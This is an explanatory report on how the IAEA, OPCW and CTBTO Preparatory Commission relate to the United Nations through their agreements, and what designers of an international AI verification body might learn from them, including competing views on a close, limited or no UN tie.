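# How the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO are tied to the United Nations, and what an international AI body could take from their agreements

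## The three bodies and their agreements with the United Nations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) check whether states keep their promises about nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear test explosions. None of them is part of the United Nations, but each has a relationship agreement with it, a treaty that sets out how the two organizations deal with each other. Among other things, the agreements cover how news of a violation reaches the Security Council, what information the UN may request, who may attend whose meetings, and how independently each body runs its own affairs.

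The designers of an international organization to verify an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (an "AI body" from here on) will have to settle the same matters. The three agreements are short and public. The IAEA's has been in use for almost seventy years, and the OPCW's and CTBTO's for a quarter of a century.

### What a relationship agreement is for

A body of this kind is created by a founding treaty or statute, which also gives it its powers. The founding treaty binds the states that join it, and they can use it to instruct the new body to report violations to the UN. It does not bind the UN, which is not a party. Without some further arrangement, the UN has no duty to circulate the body's documents, admit the head of its staff to a meeting, or put its concerns on an agenda. The relationship agreement gives the UN duties of this kind. When the Preparatory Commission's agreement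 took effect in June 2000, CTBTO (2000) reported that the Commission could now take part in UN meetings in the same capacity as the IAEA and the World Trade Organization.

According to the protocol printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), Article XVI of the Agency's founding treaty, its Statute, authorizes an agreement with the UN. The agreement had to provide that the Agency would submit reports to the UN and consider any resolution about its work that the General Assembly or one of the UN's councils adopted.

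A body can exist and carry out inspections for a while without a UN agreement. The OPCW opened in 1997 and began inspections that year, but did not sign an agreement with the UN until October 2000. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission went more than three and a half years without one. An agreement matters when a body has found something, has reached the limits of its own powers and wants others to act.

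### The parts of the UN that matter here

The UN's founding treaty, the *UN Charter* of 1945, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, and UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Article 27 requires nine votes for a decision and, except on procedural matters, the agreement of all five permanent members. Each of the five therefore has a veto, although by long practice an abstention does not count as one. Placing an item on the agenda is procedural, so a single permanent member can block action on a reported violation but not discussion of it. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI systems, both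 hold a veto.

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council, but it cannot order states to act. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Assembly gives final approval to relationship agreements on the UN's behalf, and it approved all three.

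The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and is the usual channel between the UN and other organizations. Article 99 also gives the Secretary-General the political power to bring to the Security Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten international peace. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 the Council had not yet agreed on a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026) listed seven candidates, including Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Grossi was therefore seeking a post that any permanent member could deny him while his inspectors reported on states that those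 members protect or oppose, which is at least an awkward position.

### Why none of the three is a specialized agency

The UN Charter has a standard way of attaching other organizations to the UN, but none of the three bodies is attached in this way. Article 57 concerns organizations that governments have created by treaty and that have wide responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council (a UN organ of 54 elected states) may make an agreement with such an organization, which the General Assembly must approve. Organizations attached to the UN through these agreements, such as the World Health Organization and UNESCO, are called specialized agencies.

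Article 57 does not list arms control among its fields, which alone would explain why the OPCW and the Preparatory Commission are not specialized agencies. The IAEA's status is harder to explain this way, since much of its work (nuclear power, medicine, agriculture) would fit the list. But the IAEA also has to deal with the diversion of nuclear material to bombs, and its agreement with the United Nations reflects this. Under Article III of the agreement, the IAEA reports to the General Assembly every session, to the Security Council when appropriate, and to the Economic and Social Council only on matters within that council's competence. The agreement also refers to "the specialized agencies" as a separate group with which the IAEA should cooperate.

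The procedure also differed in that the Economic and Social Council negotiated none of the three agreements. The General Assembly gave the IAEA agreement to a committee advising the Secretary-General, and asked the Secretary-General directly to negotiate those with the OPCW and CTBTO. UN organization charts list all three bodies under "related organizations", along with the World Trade Organization.

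Specialized agencies are also independent of the UN. The World Health Organization, for example, has its own treaty, members and budget, and Articles 58 and 63 of the UN Charter allow the UN to make recommendations to it but not to give it orders. The practical difference is mostly in which UN organs each type of body deals with. The Charter routes a specialized agency's dealings with the UN through the Economic and Social Council, whereas a verification body can go to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

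### The IAEA

The IAEA is based in Vienna and was established by its Statute, which entered into force on 29 July 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Much of the inspection work comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, which requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material.

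The IAEA had 181 member states in December 2025, according to a CNN fact sheet on ABC 17 News. A state can join without belonging to the UN. Under Article IV of the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors recommends an applicant and the General Conference approves it, after both have judged the state able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership.

The General Conference and the Board are the IAEA's policy-making organs (IAEA 2025). All member states meet once a year in the General Conference. The Board has 35 members and handles most business between those meetings, including accusations that a state has broken its safeguards obligations. All five permanent members of the Security Council sat on the Board for 2025–2026, alongside states such as Niger, Peru and Togo, but no Board member has a veto. A Director General runs the staff.

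### The OPCW

The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 29 April 1997. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have. Because many dangerous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, OPCW inspectors visit civilian plants as well as military sites. The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, with those closest to weapons in Schedule 1.

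According to the OPCW, inspectors begin drafting a "facility agreement" during their first inspection of a site, and this agreement governs every later inspection there. Former weapons sites and Schedule 1 facilities must have one. The inspectors and the state may agree to do without one for a Schedule 2 plant, and a Schedule 3 plant normally has none unless the state requests it.

By 2024 the Convention had 193 parties, all of them members of the OPCW. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea had done neither. The parties meet as the Conference of the States Parties and elect an Executive Council of 41 members, which supervises the work between sessions. A Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat. The Executive Council concludes the OPCW's agreements with states and other organizations, including the relationship agreement with the UN, once the Conference has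 approved them.

### The Preparatory Commission for the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force. The negotiators named 44 states, all of which must ratify before the treaty can take effect, and nine of them are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them:

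- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified and then revoked its ratification in 2023.

Support outside this group is close to universal. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the treaty to 188 signatories and 179 ratifying states, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Ratifications by states outside the 44, such as Tonga, do not bring the treaty closer to entry into force.

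The organization that the treaty would create therefore does not exist. In its place is an interim body, the Preparatory Commission, which commonly uses the initials CTBTO for itself. The signatory states set it up on 19 November 1996, and *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington, gives its duration as "indefinite". The Commission's main tasks are to build the treaty's verification system and to encourage states to sign and ratify.

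The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world to detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and traces of radioactivity. Daryl Kimball told diplomats in October 2026 that the network already runs provisionally and works better than the treaty's negotiators foresaw (*The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Until the treaty enters into force, the Commission cannot send inspectors at short notice to the site of a suspicious event.

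All states that have signed the treaty belong to the Commission, including the United States and China, which have not ratified it. The Commission meets in plenary session with all its members. It does not yet have a smaller body like the IAEA's Board, because the treaty's 51-state Executive Council will be set up only when the treaty enters into force. An Executive Secretary, currently Robert Floyd, heads the staff, known as the Provisional Technical Secretariat.

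The memberships of the three bodies mostly overlap. India and Pakistan sat on the IAEA's Board in 2025–2026 and are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but neither has signed the test-ban treaty. North Korea, which left the IAEA in 1994, belongs to none of the three bodies but is a member of the UN. One reason for a verification body to have ties to the UN is that the states it is most concerned about may never have joined it or may have left.

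### How the agreements came into force

Negotiations on the IAEA's agreement began before the Agency existed. During its 1956 session, the General Assembly asked a committee that advised the Secretary-General on peaceful atomic energy to negotiate with the commission preparing the new Agency. According to the IAEA protocol, the two groups met on 24 June 1957 and accepted the draft except for one word. The draft had the UN recognize the Agency as "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. The groups removed "primarily" and recorded in an exchange of letters their understanding that the Agency would have "the leading position in this field".

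The Agency's General Conference approved the text on 23 October 1957. The General Assembly approved it on 14 November 1957, and it entered into force that day. The agreement required only these two approvals, so it has no date of signature. On 10 August 1959, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld signed the protocol recording these events.

The OPCW's agreement took the longest. According to the United Nations chronology, the Netherlands, the OPCW's host, had the subject put on the General Assembly's agenda, and on 22 May 1997 the Assembly invited the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement. The OPCW's Conference called for one in July 1999. Louise Fréchette, the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, and José Bustani, the OPCW's Director-General, signed the text on 17 October 2000, and both organizations applied it provisionally from that day under its Article XVI. The OPCW's Conference approved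 it on 17 May 2001. The Assembly did the same on 7 September 2001 in resolution 55/283, published as *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001). The OPCW's website dates the resolution to 24 September, which is when the UN issued the document. The agreement fully entered into force later in 2001, after the two organizations had notified each other that their internal requirements were complete.

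The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's agreement took a little over six months from invitation to entry into force, against more than four years for the OPCW's. Austria, again the host state, raised the matter in the Assembly in 1999, according to a similar United Nations chronology, and on 6 December of that year the Assembly invited the Secretary-General to negotiate. The Commission approved the agreement on 5 May 2000. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, and Wolfgang Hoffmann, the Commission's Executive Secretary, signed it on 26 May. Annan submitted it to the Assembly the same day in a note, published as the United Nations' *Agreement to Regulate the Relationship* (2000). The agreement entered into force when the Assembly approved it on 15 June 2000.

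The two later agreements are very similar and share whole sentences. The IAEA's is longer, mainly because it has separate articles on statistics, technical assistance, public information and other administrative business. The table lists the articles on the four matters compared in later sections.

| | IAEA | OPCW | Preparatory Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United Nations and IAEA | United Nations and OPCW | United Nations and Preparatory Commission |
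| Date | In force 14 November 1957 | Signed and provisionally applied 17 October 2000; General Assembly approval 7 September 2001; in force 2001 | Signed 26 May 2000; in force 15 June 2000 |
| Number of articles | 24 | 16 | 17 |
| Reporting | III | II(2), IV | IV |
| Information | II, VI, IX | II(3)–(4), XIII | II(3), VII, XIII |
| Representation and agenda | VII, VIII | V, VI | III, VI |
| Autonomy or legal status | I | I | I |

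## Three views on how close an AI body should stand to the United Nations

No international organization can yet inspect an AI company or a data centre. Many people have proposed one since 2023, and their proposals imply different relationships with the UN. Some favour a close tie, with the AI body placed inside the UN or answering directly to a UN organ. Others favour a limited tie, with an autonomous organization that has its own treaty and a few defined duties to the UN, like the IAEA or the OPCW. A third group wants no tie, either because they think governments should not submit to international oversight of AI at all or because they think a smaller group of states would oversee AI better. Sorting people into these groups takes some guesswork, since most of them have written more about what to verify than about who should receive the findings.

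### What the UN already has

The UN has two bodies that deal only with AI. Both grew out of a High-level Advisory Body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a small AI office within the UN's own staff. The advisory body considered an international AI agency but did not propose one. It wrote, however, that states might have to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the report with moving the discussion from principles to the design of institutions. They belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy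 group that had urged the advisory body to propose a panel.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research for governments. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

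Neither body verifies anything. The panel cannot enter a laboratory or make a company hand over data, the Dialogue takes no binding decisions, and the Assembly confined both to non-military uses of AI. The panel's mandate allows little more than reports like the preliminary one it released in Geneva, which described harms from AI and stressed the need for guardrails.

States could give the two bodies more to do, though probably not soon. Tony Oweke, who helped secure their creation while he was digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review both comes in 2027 or 2028. He spoke of letting them work on norms and principles at that point, which is far less than inspection. Any member state can put a new resolution to the Assembly before that review. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, thinks the UN should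 concentrate on problems that cross borders, and gives the example of detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

### The case for a close tie

Guterres is the most prominent advocate of a central role for the UN, though his proposals have changed. In June 2023 he told reporters that he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. A month later, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The civil aviation organization is a UN specialized agency, the climate panel does not carry out inspections, and the IAEA is not part of the UN. His early statements are therefore about as consistent with a limited tie to the UN as with a close one.

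By 2026 he was asking for a framework and no longer explicitly for an agency. He appealed for worldwide controls on AI at the Geneva meeting in July (Global Issues, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). On 16 September he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly, he urged leaders to regulate AI and to overhaul UN institutions that were struggling to cope (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026).

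Guterres made his most specific proposal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, where he called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help implementing these measures. He wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

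The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to "evaluate and verify risks". He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In Bridgetown he did not say which organization would do the overseeing. The summit's only document, a Call to Action, did not name one either. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

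The argument for giving the job to the UN rests largely on legitimacy. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power is passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that the institutions governments built after the Second World War, including the UN, are not equipped for it. He still thinks the UN should lead, because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. He noted that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

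Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the same argument on behalf of small states, which she said often have no chance to "share perspective in the rules that affect them". According to allAfrica, she agreed that an AI developer should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the developer's models in an emergency. Barbados is unlikely to be invited to join a club of AI powers, but it has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as the United States.

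A lack of interest among governments is no longer the obstacle. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The case also rests on the Security Council's power to bind every UN member, which an autonomous organization lacks. A government planning a secret AI project has little reason to join a treaty against it, but a Council decision would bind that government anyway. In resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council did not wait for a treaty before requiring all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups.

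The Council has also created its own inspectorates, the nearest precedent for a close tie. After the Gulf War of 1991, it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy them. UNSCOM had much wider rights of access than the IAEA had in its ordinary inspections, and it destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. But it depended on agreement among the permanent members, and by 1998 they no longer agreed about Iraq. The inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes, and newspapers soon reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence. The Council took a year to agree on a successor. An AI inspectorate created by the Council would presumably start with strong powers and run the same risks, but the states it most needed to inspect would include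 permanent members.

Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga nominated to succeed Guterres, has also used the nuclear comparison, telling AFP on 16 September 2026 that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she considered an understanding between the United States and China essential. She admitted that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem and argued that a Secretary-General has the authority to step in when that happens, but she did not commit to changing which states hold a veto. Nuclear regulation includes the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a series of bilateral deals between Washington and Moscow, so the comparison does not settle how close to the UN an AI regulator would stand.

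Neither A-Baki nor anyone else has secured the post. In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members voted to discourage her, ABC News reported. One permanent member voted against Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and three against Rafael Grossi of the IAEA. On 5 December Guterres called the Council "paralysed". He blamed divisions among the great powers and named Russia and the United States as permanent members involved in war or something close to it, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

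This weakens the argument from binding decisions more than the argument from legitimacy. The General Assembly can still meet, debate and set up new bodies when the Council is stuck. But the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself, so the Council's powers would in practice reach only other states. Those powers would still be useful if, say, a third country offered its data centres to a company that wanted to escape the rules.

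### The case for a limited tie

People who want a separate organization usually start from the IAEA. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. Their post does not mention the UN. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in early 2025 that a body like the IAEA should monitor unsafe projects, with a sort of "technical UN" above it. He seems to have meant a new organization fit for the purpose, not the existing UN.

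A body that faithfully copied the IAEA would still be tied to the UN, because it would take on the duty to report to the Security Council that the IAEA has under its Statute and its agreement with the UN. Such an autonomous body has some advantages over a UN organ. Its members have accepted inspection in advance, by treaty. Its governing organ can decide by vote without any state having a veto, as the IAEA's Board does. It also keeps inspecting while the Security Council is deadlocked, and it can still refer cases it cannot handle alone to the Council.

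*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, compares international agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls to draw lessons for AI. For each, it examines what powers the body has, how states govern it and what happens when a state breaks the rules. Its lessons cover, among other things, the balance of power between members, the trade-off between transparency and security, and enforcement, all of which bear on the tie to the UN. For example, a state will want to know who sees the inspectors' reports before it lets them into a laboratory whose models are worth billions and may have military uses.

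The published draft treaties are more detailed on verification than on what should follow a violation:

- Andrea Miotti and Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power. They leave the agency that would enforce the ban to later negotiations, and any agreement with the UN would have to wait at least as long.
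- Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and then drew up their own. Above a threshold of computing power, developers would face audits of their models, their security and their internal governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits, and it could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.
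- Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and to stop dangerous research, and would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

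None of these three papers mentions the UN or the Security Council in its abstract. The omission is understandable, since the papers are mostly meant to show that verification is possible at all, but it leaves the design unfinished. Suppose that inspectors under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues found an undeclared cluster of chips in a country outside the coalition. The coalition could respond by itself, or it could take the matter to the Council, where both of the coalition's leading members have a veto. An organization that leaves the response to the coalition is very different from one that refers cases to the Council, and someone would have to choose between them before negotiating an agreement with the UN. The network of national institutes proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is not an international organization, so it might also have no legal standing to sign such an agreement.

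Company leaders later took parts of this agenda to the Security Council in person, at a high-level meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described the heads of major AI firms as pleading with the UN to set controls, but their requests were narrower than that. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast systems for reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most advanced models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs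 the UN's scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. A well-run mailing list could handle some of this, and either a UN office or an autonomous treaty body could handle all of it.

A more basic objection is that the IAEA model cannot work for AI. Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He said that developers may keep their best work secret, and that the technology has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

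Kozyulin's argument is convincing for software that anyone can copy, but less so for the largest projects, which need big data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips. They found six largely independent ways states could eventually check such work, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They also warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. If Kozyulin is right, an AI body would have few findings to report, and its agreement with the UN would hardly matter.

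### The case for no tie

The United States government rejected international control of AI at the Security Council in both 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In September 2026 he said that the rapid development of AI was no reason to restrict it through international controls, according to *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) also reports that the United States rejected international controls at that month's meeting, while China called for shared global governance. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said he opposed such control because bureaucracy and centralization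 would hinder people from benefiting from AI adoption.

The United States has objected even to a UN body with no power over anyone. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Associated Press reported that an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The US position is less hostile to verification itself. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. On AI itself, his administration has preferred to deal with the companies. In September 2026, Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for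 independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Oweke, who wants a larger role for the UN, told Stokel-Walker that anything beyond discussion would require convincing the US government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

Others favour oversight but want to keep it away from the UN. Robert Trager and colleagues describe one way to do this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met an international standard, and leave companies to national regulators. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. Each member would enforce the rules at its own border, so no case would have to go to the Security Council.

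One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there. This is about the best available evidence that a small group can change the behaviour of countries outside it. But the task force had some help from the UN Security Council, which in resolution 1617 of 2005 strongly urged all states to apply the task force's standards.

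French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested a similar use of market access. According to allAfrica, he said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering markets. Amodei went further in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which supported a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, gain a lead in AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. His proposals to the Security Council two years later were much more inclusive, calling for agreements that every country could support.

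Small groups can move faster, and an AI agreement may not need many members. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. He meant this as a warning, but it also implies that an agreement between those two countries would cover much of the problem. A Western coalition would leave out one of them, China. It could deny China chips and markets, but it could not send an inspector to a Chinese data centre without China's consent.

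China's policy combines two of the three views. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. Two months earlier, however, China had founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places WAICO outside the UN system and lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among its founding members.

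Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that WAICO's founding agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. This promise does not oblige WAICO to report to the UN, or the UN to consider its reports. Those obligations would require a relationship agreement. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and do not include inspection.

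Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech he said that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. He may have hoped to draw the new organization towards the UN. If he fails, China and its partners could end up with one AI organization and the United States and its allies with another, and neither could check the other's members.

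### Where the views part

The three views lead to different answers on a few practical questions, each of which the IAEA, the OPCW or the Preparatory Commission has already had to settle for itself.

The AI body's tie to the UN would affect who decides when a violation goes to the Security Council. If the body belonged to the UN, the Council could demand a report at any time. In an autonomous body, the member states would normally discuss the case first, and a majority might prefer not to report it. If the body had no tie to the UN, any UN member could still bring the case to the Council under Article 35 of the UN Charter, which covers disputes and dangerous situations, but it would be making its own accusation without an independent finding to support it.

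The views also differ on what the AI body must disclose. Countries without leading AI companies, such as Barbados, would gain most if the body had to inform the UN. The countries that host those companies will worry about exposing trade secrets and security flaws that an attacker could use. A small coalition could keep secrets more easily, so outsiders would have less reason to believe what it told them.

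A seat at UN meetings may be worth less than it sounds. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council in September 2026 without a relationship agreement, because the Council was willing to hear them. An agreement is useful only if it gives the AI body something it could not get by invitation, such as a hearing that a powerful member does not want.

An organization's independence depends partly on law and partly on who pays its staff, who chooses its executive head and whose help its inspectors need in the field. Supporters of a limited tie have to show that an organization can be required to send the UN reports and cooperate with it without taking its orders. Supporters of no tie face a similar problem, because an organization that is free of the UN may still depend on the one or two governments that founded it.

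The last disagreement is about timing. Guterres wants a framework within a year, but the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it was signed in 1993. The General Assembly could create a UN body by resolution, and a coalition could begin with whichever states were ready. An autonomous treaty body would have to wait for ratifications unless its founders let an interim organization start work and deal with the UN before the treaty enters into force.

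## Who decides that the Security Council is told of a violation

At the IAEA and the OPCW, a meeting of member states, not the inspectors, decides whether to report a violation to the Security Council. The test-ban treaty provides for the same arrangement if it ever enters into force. The relationship agreements mostly repeat duties already in the founding treaties, so readers need both texts to work out who can report what.

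### What each body has to report

The IAEA has the broadest reporting duties of the three organizations. Besides requiring a yearly report to the General Assembly, Article III of its agreement with the UN, as printed by the IAEA, requires the Agency to notify the Security Council "whenever" its work raises questions within the Council's competence. The Agency must also report to the Council and the Assembly "any case of non-compliance" within the meaning of Article XII.C of its Statute. The case does not have to be serious, and the report does not have to go through the Secretary-General.

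Under Article XII.C, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance that it "finds to have occurred", and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board can also cut off the Agency's assistance or ask for material and equipment back. The duty in the relationship agreement therefore depends on a finding that only the Board can make. Even a Director General who is certain that a state has cheated cannot use this clause to report it to the Security Council without that finding.

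The OPCW has to report much less. Under Article II(2) of the agreement that the UN General Assembly approved in 2001, its Executive Council brings cases "of particular gravity and urgency" to the attention of the Assembly and the Security Council, and its Conference of the States Parties does the same for cases "of particular gravity". The wording comes from Article VIII, paragraph 36, and Article XII, paragraph 4, of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which do not define gravity or urgency. In less serious cases, the Executive Council can ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline, inform the other parties, or send the matter to the Conference with recommendations.

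Under the Convention, the Executive Council takes urgent cases "directly" to the UN. The relationship agreement also says "directly" but adds that the case goes "through the Secretary-General". The two are compatible if "directly" means without waiting for the Conference, which meets in regular session only once a year. The agreement gives the Secretary-General no power to hold a case back.

Article IV of the same agreement also restricts the OPCW's Director-General, who reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council only "as duly mandated by the Executive Council". If the Conference takes measures against a state, the Director-General needs the Conference's instructions before informing the UN. The IAEA's agreement has no such wording about its Director General.

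The Preparatory Commission has no duty to report violations. Article IV of its agreement, published by the United Nations (2000), requires it to keep the UN informed of its activities and says that it "may" submit reports to the UN's principal organs through the Secretary-General. This makes sense while the test-ban treaty is not in force, because no state can violate it yet. The Commission's staff pass their monitoring data to the signatory states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Referral would still be optional after the treaty enters into force, since under Article V the Conference, or the Executive Council if the case is urgent, "may" bring a case to the UN's attention.

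The lack of a referral clause has not mattered much so far. North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, the monitoring network detected all of them, and the Security Council responded each time with sanctions. But North Korea announced its tests, and a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. A company secretly training a prohibited AI model would be more like a state hiding uranium in a warehouse, because the outside world may learn of either violation only if inspectors establish it.

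| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban organization, once its treaty is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of Governors | Executive Council or Conference | Conference, or Executive Council if the case is urgent |
| Which cases | Any non-compliance the Board finds | Cases of "particular gravity", and for the Executive Council also of urgency | Left open |
| Duty or choice | Duty | Duty | Choice |
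| Votes needed | More than half of those voting | Executive Council: two-thirds of all 41 members. Conference: two-thirds of those voting, if consensus fails | Executive Council: two-thirds of all 51 members. Conference: two-thirds of those voting, if consensus fails |
| Route | No intermediary | Through the Secretary-General | Not specified |

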